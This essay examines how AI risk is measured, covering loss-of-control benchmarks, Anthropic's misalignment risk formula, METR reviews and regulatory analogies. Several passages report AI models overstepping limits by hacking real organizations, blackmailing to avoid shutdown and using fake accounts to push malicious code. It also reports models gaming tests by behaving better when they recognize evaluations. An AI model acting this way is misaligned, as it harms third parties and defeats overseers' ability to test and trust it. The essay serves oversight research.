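| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, copying or improving itself, or automating AI research |

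Even the figure of 844 overstates how many questions address loss of control. It includes 813 questions on "misalignment with human intent", most of which test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer those correctly and still disable a safeguard. The other 31 questions concern autonomy, power-seeking and a model's ability to reason about itself.

The study is good evidence that the standard public benchmarks of 2025 barely covered loss of control. It is much weaker evidence for the attention hypothesis, because companies that cared about a danger built their own tests for it. The same benchmarks had only 17 questions on knowledge of chemical, biological and similar weapons, yet Anthropic ran its own trial on biological weapons and built filters because of it.

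The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort. Running a model through thousands of multiple-choice questions takes little effort, while a realistic test of whether an AI agent would sabotage a project may take researchers weeks to build. One general knowledge benchmark, MMLU, supplied 59% of the questions. Most of its supposed tests of hallucination (making things up) are ordinary exam questions where any wrong answer counts as one.

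Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out specialized and often confidential tests by organizations such as METR. They reply, fairly, that the public can't hold a company to account with tests that aren't part of the standard public record. They also suggest that, before highly autonomous models existed, benchmark designers concentrated on failures people had already seen, such as falsehoods and prejudice. If so, the designers measured those failures because people already cared about them, which reverses the cause and effect in the hypothesis.

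### Newer tests and their limits

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues had already reported simulations in which AI models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. They have since added four case studies that bear on loss of control. In these, AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes and coached whistleblowers.

In the summer of 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR called the evaluation "a big step forward" in judging whether a new model poses a risk of catastrophic loss of control. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. METR warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

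That warning proved sound within a year. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't find the upper limit of what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models, on mistakes it had seen Mythos 5 make and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

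A danger can therefore go unscored once the tests become too easy, but people don't necessarily stop paying attention to it. By October, METR was examining how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, this time with extensive non-public data, rather than moving on to something easier to test.

### Anthropic's formula for misalignment

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's risk report has a formula for the risk from misalignment, but the company filled it in with words instead of numbers. The report's definition of misalignment, as Mowshowitz quotes it, excludes honest mistakes. Under that definition, a particular computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's written principles.

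Anthropic lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, including a model holding back on safety research, copying itself out of the company, and undermining a government's decisions. It also classifies misalignment by whether anyone knows about it and how widely it occurs. Testers would expect to come across "pervasive" misalignment because it affects a broad range of situations, but they could miss "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in narrower circumstances.

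For each type, the risk is the product of three terms:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that remains unmitigated

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, the flaw would do $1 trillion of damage, and safeguards would prevent 90% of that damage. The expected loss is 5% of $1 trillion, multiplied by the remaining 10%, or $5 billion. Anthropic adds the results for the three types to get the risk from the eight pathways. The table gives the ratings that Anthropic's claims imply.

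| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Unmitigated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with probability | Low |

Mowshowitz notes that the formula is true by definition and doubts that anyone could measure its terms. Still, the formula makes disagreements easier to locate. Mowshowitz accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but rejects the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate the harm. If the company hasn't noticed that a model is misaligned, it probably hasn't done anything about it.

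Several ratings also assume that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false, so these ratings are correlated.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false. If it is true, the probability of severe misalignment and the unmitigated fraction are both 1%. If it is false, they are 20% and 90%. Averaging each term across the two cases and then multiplying the averages gives about 0.29%. The correct calculation multiplies the terms within each case and then averages the products, which gives about 1.8%, about six times as much. Almost all of that risk comes from the case in which the assumption is false.

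### What "low" times "low" comes to

Mowshowitz doesn't think "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have strict definitions. Multiplying two "low" probabilities gives one in 10,000 if "low" means 1%, but one in 100 if it means 10%. A tenfold disagreement about the word becomes a hundredfold disagreement about the risk, and a third "low" probability would make it a thousandfold.

The next table puts invented numbers into Anthropic's formula for two hypothetical readers. One takes "very low", "low" and "somewhat low" to mean 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the other takes them to mean 1%, 10% and 50%. Both take "high" to mean 100%. To keep the calculation simple, harm is the chance that the misalignment would be catastrophic, and the missing harm rating is set to 100%.

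| Type of misalignment | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.01% | 1% |
| Unknown and pervasive | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 0.01% | 1% |
| Total for the eight pathways | 0.03% | 2.5% |

Both readers should buy the $1 billion safeguard from the earlier example, which is worthwhile if a $10 trillion disaster has more than a 0.02% chance. Only the second should accept the $100 billion delay, which requires a chance above 2%. Anthropic's wording is therefore precise enough to decide whether to buy the safeguard, but not whether to accept the delay.

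The eight pathways are also only part of the total risk. Anthropic assesses deliberately engineered misalignment separately, whether a person or an AI system is responsible, and rates that risk "low". The total can't be smaller than any of its parts, so it must be at least "low". For the first reader, a 1% risk from engineered misalignment would be more than thirty times the combined risk from the eight pathways.

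Mowshowitz noticed this problem. According to the same post, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" for the overall risk, even though one part of that risk was rated "low". The two ratings can be consistent only if "low" means something different for the part than for the whole.

Anthropic gives pathways it hasn't listed a separate term, which it considers low because it believes its threat modelling is sufficient. This term is the hardest to support, because the main evidence for it is that Anthropic's staff tried to think of everything. Mowshowitz objects that a company's plans for eight dangers it has thought about are a poor guide to how it would handle one it hasn't. Anthropic had already overlooked such a danger when it failed to consider the contractors whose conversations bypassed its biological filters.

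The eight pathways also all involve a model doing harm on purpose. Mowshowitz thinks recent failures at OpenAI mostly involved AI agents causing incidental harm while pursuing something else.

The table of contents of Anthropic's report shows about twelve pages on whether unknown pervasive misalignment is likely and about two on whether the report's list of pathways is complete. The attention hypothesis predicts this pattern, since Anthropic has experiments and test results on the first question. But page count is a crude measure of attention, and there may simply be less to write about the second question.

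### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic published its first full assessment of misalignment risk in October 2025, as a trial run. That assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still "very low" in February 2026 and rose to "low" in August. Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

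On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, reported three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems during a hacking test. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

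The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some it should have included. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found the missing set and a fourth incident in it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious.

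The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from its models "very low" while it had evidence of that incident in its own files. Nobody was counting such events, so nobody noticed this one for about seven months. That supports the hypothesis, although a rival's disclosure, rather than a new score, prompted Anthropic to look.

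The incidents also had no obvious place in the formula, since hacking an outside organization during a test isn't one of the eight pathways. Anthropic's staff used their judgement to override the formula, raising the rating because the incidents made them less certain about the company's argument as a whole. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

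The August rating left out some of the most worrying evidence. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking exercise and affected real people. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed those transcripts when it published the August report.

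Nine in 43 is 21%, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 11% to 35%. So researchers can now count some of the behaviour that people fear could lead to a loss of control, but only under specific test conditions.

METR published its review of Anthropic's misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic described but could do little to check that evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR had reached a similar conclusion about February's verdict on automated research.

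### Models that recognize tests

Hospitals and law schools reacted to being measured. An AI model can also react if it can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. The resulting model cheated more often on a set of coding tasks. It cheated significantly less when researchers presented the same tasks as a test of cheating, and it often reasoned that the test called for honest behaviour. The model it was trained from cheated about as often either way. Because Anthropic produced the fault on purpose, the experiment shows that a model can behave like this but not how many ordinary models do.

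A model's score can improve solely because the model gets better at recognizing tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model cheats 20% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it and 1% of the time when it thinks somebody is. If it recognizes half of all tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 10.5%. If a later version recognizes 95% of tests but is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to just under 2%, even though the model cheats as often as before outside tests.

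Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models had improved through training or had detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A lower rate of bad behaviour can't settle the question, because it would follow from either explanation.

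This problem is worse for loss of control than for most dangers, because a model willing to deceive people is also more likely to hide that willingness from testers. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its report that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, but argues that this awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned.

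Developers can add to the problem by training a model for the tests it will face. Claude also raised this concern when Anthropic had it review the risk assessment.

A record without attempts to escape control may be less reassuring than it looks for another reason. Mowshowitz argues that a capable model might not try to escape until it expected to succeed. The count of attempts could stay at zero for years and then rise suddenly, as portfolio B in the banking example looked safe until its first $400 million loss. Anthropic also acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

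Getting models to treat every situation as a test wouldn't solve the problem. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions described a simulation, but the models broke into real systems. A model that treats its situation as a test may act more carefully if the test appears to measure honesty, but less carefully if its victims appear not to be real.

### Scores that bring loss of control into view

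Formal risk assessment has also drawn attention to loss of control. Until October 2025, the requirements in Anthropic's scaling policy had taken effect mainly because of concerns about deliberate misuse by people. Bowman and colleagues wrote their pilot report as practice for obligations the policy might later impose, so staff analysed misalignment partly because they expected a rule to require it. They did this nine months before the company disclosed its first hacking incidents. By August 2026, misalignment came first among the dangers in the risk report and took up at least 66 of its 186 pages.

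Lists and forecasts can also keep loss of control in view. Prandi and colleagues found that no benchmark question tested whether a model can evade oversight, and they could report this gap only because the EU's Code had listed that capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard shows a separate weekly forecast of the chance that AI leaves humanity disempowered, whether or not anything has happened that week.

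Politicians seem to have responded more to events. On September 30, 2026, two months after OpenAI's disclosure, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president testified about the Hugging Face incident and similar problems across the industry (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Senators who wait for incidents may act too late, because the first serious loss of control could be irreversible.

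Assessments that focus on catastrophe may instead draw attention away from harms to people's rights and jobs. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It omits biased decisions and largely omits unemployment, which the company studies elsewhere. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe in terms of deaths, serious injuries and financial damage, so ten thousand unfair refusals of a visa or a pension would probably never meet its definition.

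The benchmarks contain about 56,000 questions on discrimination, although 96% of those come from one benchmark, and none on evading oversight. If attention depended only on what people could measure, discrimination would dominate Anthropic's risk report and loss of control would hardly appear in it.

Unemployment is an even clearer exception. Governments have counted jobs and wages for decades, so the data are far better than those on misalignment. Unemployment is still largely missing from the report because Anthropic limited its scope to catastrophes and didn't treat job losses as one. This fits Ocasio's theory better than the claim that attention follows numbers, since Anthropic's categories determined what its staff wrote about. Measurement may matter more within a category, as the twelve pages and the two pages suggest.

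Cyberattacks are also missing from the report's main categories, which Mowshowitz finds odd. Researchers have benchmarks for hacking, records of past attacks and several models of the expected losses. Anthropic even raised its misalignment rating because of hacking incidents, but the report gives no overall rating for the risk of cyberattacks.

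## Can a risk score keep judgement and unmeasured harms in view?

Anthropic's staff wrote at length about misalignment, which is hard to measure, because their report had a section for it. A scoring system might therefore keep people's attention on dangers the scores don't measure if its designers set aside a place for them. American nuclear regulators have been trying to do this since the 1970s.

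### Reactors and meteorites

In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400. The team listed the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the chance of each failure and combined the estimates, much as SaferAI's modellers later did for cyberattacks. They put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In their summary for the public, they concluded that 1,000 deaths from an accident at any of 100 reactors were about as likely as 1,000 deaths from a meteorite.

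A panel chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis then reviewed the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated", according to a summary from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They also found that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms, and had written the study so unclearly that outside experts struggled to follow its reasoning. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis praised the method and agreed that the findings might be right, but said there was no way to measure whether they were.

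The electricity industry's research institute thought the study had exaggerated the danger. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's estimates were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it also found the study's error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. Reviewers can see that a range leaves out a source of error without knowing the right answer, so people who disagree about the size of a danger may still agree that an estimate of it is too precise.

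The NRC accepted the panel's findings in January 1979 and withdrew its endorsement of the summary, though it wrote at the time that it still supported the study as a whole. About ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a meltdown in 500 years of reactor operation was about 2.5%, and American commercial reactors had probably not run for much longer than that in total. One accident couldn't show whether the estimate was too low or the accident was bad luck. It gave more support to the study's account of how accidents happen, which had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important dangers. Both contributed to the accident.

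American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. If the true rate were one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be only about 2%. But it would be 82% at Rasmussen's rate and 98% at a rate 12 times lower, so more than four decades of operation can't show whether the study or its industry critics were closer to the truth.

### Decisions that use numbers without resting on them

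The NRC kept using risk calculations but changed their role in decisions. Its policy statement *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) encouraged staff to use them more widely and told them to apply numerical safety goals "with appropriate consideration of uncertainties". The NRC distinguishes "risk-based" decisions, which rely only on calculated risk, from "risk-informed" ones, in which officials also consider other engineering evidence.

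Suppose a nuclear plant's owner wants to test an emergency pump every six months instead of every three. Under the NRC's 1998 guidance, the owner has to calculate how much this would raise the chance of core damage, and an increase of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. The owner also has to show that the plant would still meet existing rules, keep adequate safety margins and have several independent barriers against an accident. The NRC can therefore reject the proposal because the calculated increase is too large, but it can't approve it just because the increase is small.

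The independent barriers give some protection against unmeasured dangers. If nobody has thought of a particular valve fault, the calculation will omit it, but a second barrier may still contain the accident. Similarly, an AI company could require a person to approve an AI agent's access to the company's most sensitive systems, even if it had calculated that the risk was negligible. The sceptical banks in Mikes's study treated their models in much the same way without needing a written rule.

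A rule like this is hard to enforce because officials can give a number more weight than they admit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that the NRC approved cuts in safety margins using incomplete and inaccurate accident probabilities. Nobody can compare American plants with identical ones regulated purely by judgement or purely by calculation, so the evidence that the risk-informed approach made reactors safer is indirect. The approach does show that a regulator can use a disputed number for decades while acknowledging the dispute.

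### A quality grade for every number

Organizations could also report an estimate's weaknesses alongside it. In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), Silvio Funtowicz and the philosopher Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation for this called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Scientists usually report the first three. The assessment is an overall judgement of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree is a grade for how people produced it.

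In an invented example, a company's experts estimate the chance that one of its AI agents will escape. The pedigree entries are grades from 0 to 4 on four criteria from later work by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues.

| Part | Entry for the invented estimate |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 0.2 |
| Unit | Percent chance per year that an agent copies itself out of the company and runs unnoticed for a week |
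| Spread | 0.02 to 2 |
| Assessment | Probably too low, because the experts assumed that the monitoring software works |
| Pedigree: proxy | 1 (the agents' scores in a simulated office are only weakly related to the event) |
| Pedigree: evidence | 1 (educated guesses) |
| Pedigree: method | 2 (structured interviews with experts, which some specialists accept and others don't) |
| Pedigree: validation | 0 (nobody has compared the estimate with independent data) |

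A committee that saw only "0.2%" might treat it like the failure rate from a jailbreak test. The jailbreak rate would get a high grade for evidence, because testers counted hundreds or thousands of attempts. If the committee also saw the grades, it could tell that nobody had counted anything to get the 0.2%.

The pedigree grades are ordinal levels, so they have the same weaknesses as other levels. Adding them up gives 4 out of 16, or 25%, which hides the zero for validation. Printing the four grades separately is safer. Somebody also has to choose the grades, and a company that grades its own estimates has a reason to be generous.

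Researchers have applied NUSAP to environmental and energy models, so it is workable. There is much less evidence that officials who see the grades make better decisions. The grades also apply only to numbers that exist. But an organization could add a row for a danger it hasn't estimated, fill in the unit and leave the numeral blank. The committee would then see the danger listed every time it met.

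### Checking the question as well as the sum

Modellers often test an estimate by changing its inputs, a method called sensitivity analysis. In the hypothetical ransomware example, multiplying or dividing all three inputs by three gives losses from $1.3 million to $972 million. Changing one input at a time by the same factor gives only $12 million to $108 million, so a modeller who reported just that test could make a fragile estimate look fairly robust.

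Even the better test takes the model's purpose for granted. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues (2013) therefore proposed sensitivity auditing, a checklist of seven rules for examining how people built a model and what they want to use it for. An auditor looks, for example, for unstated assumptions and for signs that the modellers understated the uncertainty. The auditor also asks whether the modellers chose the right thing to calculate, even if their arithmetic is correct.

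An auditor of the invented 0.2% figure would want to know who paid for it, and whether the company would have published a figure of 5%. The auditor might also notice that the figure covers only escape, so it leaves out an agent that stays inside the company and quietly sabotages its safety research. No amount of work on the figure would have revealed that unmeasured harm.

Almost any estimate of a rare catastrophe depends on debatable assumptions, so a critic can use the sensitivity auditing checklist to dismiss whichever estimate they dislike. A company could audit a high estimate of its risks severely and leave a low one unaudited. The checklist is more useful when the auditor applies the same questions to both estimates, and to the claim that no estimate is needed.

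### When people disagree about the outcome

Some disagreements about AI would remain even if everyone had the same data. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, argues in *Keep It Complex* (2010) that expert advisers too often treat every kind of incomplete knowledge as risk that can be calculated. Stirling distinguishes doubts about how likely an outcome is from doubts about which outcomes are possible or how to describe them. The AI examples below are invented or come from the cases above.

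| Kind of incomplete knowledge | What people lack | AI example | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Little: they know the outcomes and the probabilities | How often a filter fails a standard test | Calculate |
| Uncertainty | Probabilities | Whether a state will steal a model's weights | Compare scenarios and prefer safeguards that help in most of them |
| Ambiguity | Agreement about the outcomes | Whether officials who always follow an AI system's advice have lost control | Ask people with different views to judge the options, and publish where they differ |
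| Ignorance | Knowledge of some outcomes | The contractors' unfiltered access, before anyone noticed it | Keep watching, and avoid decisions that nobody can reverse |

Stirling uses a comparison of 63 peer-reviewed studies on the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Individual studies often gave narrow ranges, but their results differed so much that a reader could find support for very different rankings of the same technologies. The researchers had chosen to include different things, so better arithmetic within each study wouldn't have helped much.

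Ryan Budish's *AI's Risky Business* (2021) makes a related argument about AI, calling for embracing ambiguity instead of expecting to put a number on every harm. For example, a company that wants to know how much its hiring software humiliates rejected applicants could score humiliation from 1 to 5. It could instead ask some of those applicants what happened and give the committee their answers along with its test results.

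People who treat probability as a degree of belief would object that they can put a number on any of the four. They can, and sometimes should, because a committee still has to compare the cost of a safeguard with something. But a 5% "chance of losing control" hides a disagreement if half the committee counts dependence on AI advice as losing control and the other half counts only a rebellion. The members need to separate those outcomes before they estimate anything. The main danger of Stirling's approach is delay, because a company that doesn't want to act can always say that people are still discussing what the outcome means.

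### A reviewer with the power to object

All of these methods depend on somebody willing to question a number. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on how banks should organize such questioning. They used the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people who understand a model, didn't build it and have enough influence to get it changed. They told banks to list their models, examine the reasoning and data behind them, and compare predictions with results. They also warned against using sound models for the wrong purpose. The guidance lacked the force of law, but examiners could criticize a bank for falling short of it.

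By the supervisors' definition, METR's challenge to Anthropic's risk reports was only partly effective, because it couldn't make the company change a verdict.

A reviewer inside the organization may have more influence and still fail. Early in 2012, JPMorgan Chase's own reviewers approved a new value-at-risk model for a portfolio of credit derivatives that was close to its risk limits. After the bank introduced the model, the measured risk fell by about half, and traders kept building up positions that lost more than $6 billion that year. The bank's investigation later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two figures instead of their average, which halves the result. The approval was in one respect worse than no review, because it gave managers a reason to trust the lower figure.

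### A severity rating for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security specialists use for software flaws. The rating covers how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Anthropic had already published a draft scale that considers similar factors, and had worked on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

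Anthropic's draft covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer grades a jailbreak on four axes: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily criminals could find the technique. The scorer then adds the four grades to get a provisional level.

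Adding grades together can hide an extreme one. Suppose one jailbreak gets 4 for capability and 0 on the other axes, because it reveals a single devastating flaw and only one trusted researcher knows how to use it. Another gets 1 on every axis, so both total 4. Anthropic's draft addresses this by letting the scorer raise the provisional level but never lower it. For example, the scorer can raise it if an output is severe enough to require a response on its own, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. This is a good way to include judgement because staff who want to protect a launch can't use their discretion to lower the level, though they could still choose lower grades in the first place.

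Researchers currently send jailbreaks to Anthropic for review, so the company judges flaws in its own product. The draft invites comments on the scale but doesn't describe a way to appeal a score. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that AI companies listen to such reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would at least let a researcher point to the grade in dispute, but that would make little difference unless an independent body settled the dispute.

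Someone scoring a jailbreak could cite an unmeasured harm from it as a reason to raise its level. But the scale doesn't cover loss of control, because a model that breaks into another company's systems without anyone tricking it hasn't been jailbroken.

The scale can also miss a gradual increase in danger. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe software flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, when no other tool could find the flaw, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects it. That low score is reasonable for an old flaw that defenders have had years to fix. But if five companies release equally dangerous models, a jailbreak of any one of them may add little to what attackers can get from the other four. Jailbreaks of all five could then score low even if attackers had become much more capable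 than a year earlier.

### Pricing a disaster before it happens

A severity rating describes a flaw, so somebody still has to estimate what an attack exploiting it would cost. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government make insurers estimate such costs for the most severe AI risks. The government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, as part of a federal programme that would share the losses from a real attack.

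In such an exercise, the government would write the scenario and insurers would estimate their losses. Suppose the Treasury describes an AI-assisted attack that stops card payments across the country for a week. Two similar insurers estimate that they would pay out $2 billion and $3 billion, and a third estimates $40 billion. If the Treasury asked the third insurer why, it might find that this insurer had read its contracts more carefully and the other two had overlooked thousands of policies covering lost business. The exercise would be useful even if nobody knew how likely the attack was, because each insurer only has to assume that it happens.

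Treasury officials would be well placed to contest an estimate because they could compare insurers' answers. AI developers and the public could contest it only if the government published enough detail. The estimates would include a harm only if an insurance policy covered it. They would capture spoiled stock and closed shops, but if a society could no longer correct its AI systems, that might not lead to any claims. The government could partly fix this by asking other agencies to describe each scenario's uninsured effects in words, next to the insurers' total.

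Insurers might also answer carelessly, because they would lose nothing by getting a hypothetical disaster wrong. Gabriel Weil has suggested requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own money at stake. This would give insurers a reason to investigate developers, but an insurer with $20 billion would lose the same $20 billion in a $50 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one, so its premiums would not reflect most of the difference.

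### A hazard scale set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would move the job of defining danger from developers to federal agencies. NIST, the federal standards institute, would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

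Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities, and check that the safeguards match the risk. The idea comes from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners could object while a company was still building a model, which METR has mostly been unable to do. The proposal doesn't specify who would assign a model to a level, or how a company or an outside researcher could appeal. Those details matter because a developer would have a strong reason to argue for the lower of two levels.

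One of the proposal's two precedents is the Energy Department's system for nuclear facilities, which sorts them largely by how much radioactive material they hold, a quantity inspectors can measure. The other is biosafety levels for laboratories, which depend more on expert judgement about a microbe and what people will do with it. AI is closer to biosafety, particularly for loss of control, because nobody has a measure equivalent to kilograms of plutonium. If the agencies required a measurable quantity for every level, they might write precise rules for hacking but only vague ones for loss of control.

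Loss of control would still be handled better than under the jailbreak rating or the insurance exercise, because the agencies would have to write about it and attach safeguards to it. They could follow the nuclear regulators in requiring independent barriers at the higher levels, whatever the test results. They could also put a model in a higher level when nobody has a good test for a danger.

This scale would leave out other harms because the examiners would deal strictly with national security. An unfair visa system or a chatbot that harms its users would be outside their remit. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects more generally to assessments that start from a model's capabilities, arguing that harms come from the way people, institutions and technology interact. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, after which the government spent $14.5 billion on flood defences, although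 weakened public services had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, examiners could confirm that a model has every safeguard its level requires while the hospitals and power companies that an attacker would target remain easy to break into.

The essay recommends starting from a harm, mapping everything that contributes to it, and then bringing in people outside the AI companies who know about those contributing factors. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these people would include the nurses who have to work without computers. Although the nurses couldn't assign the model a hazard level, they could tell the examiners how many hours the hospital can keep its patients safe.
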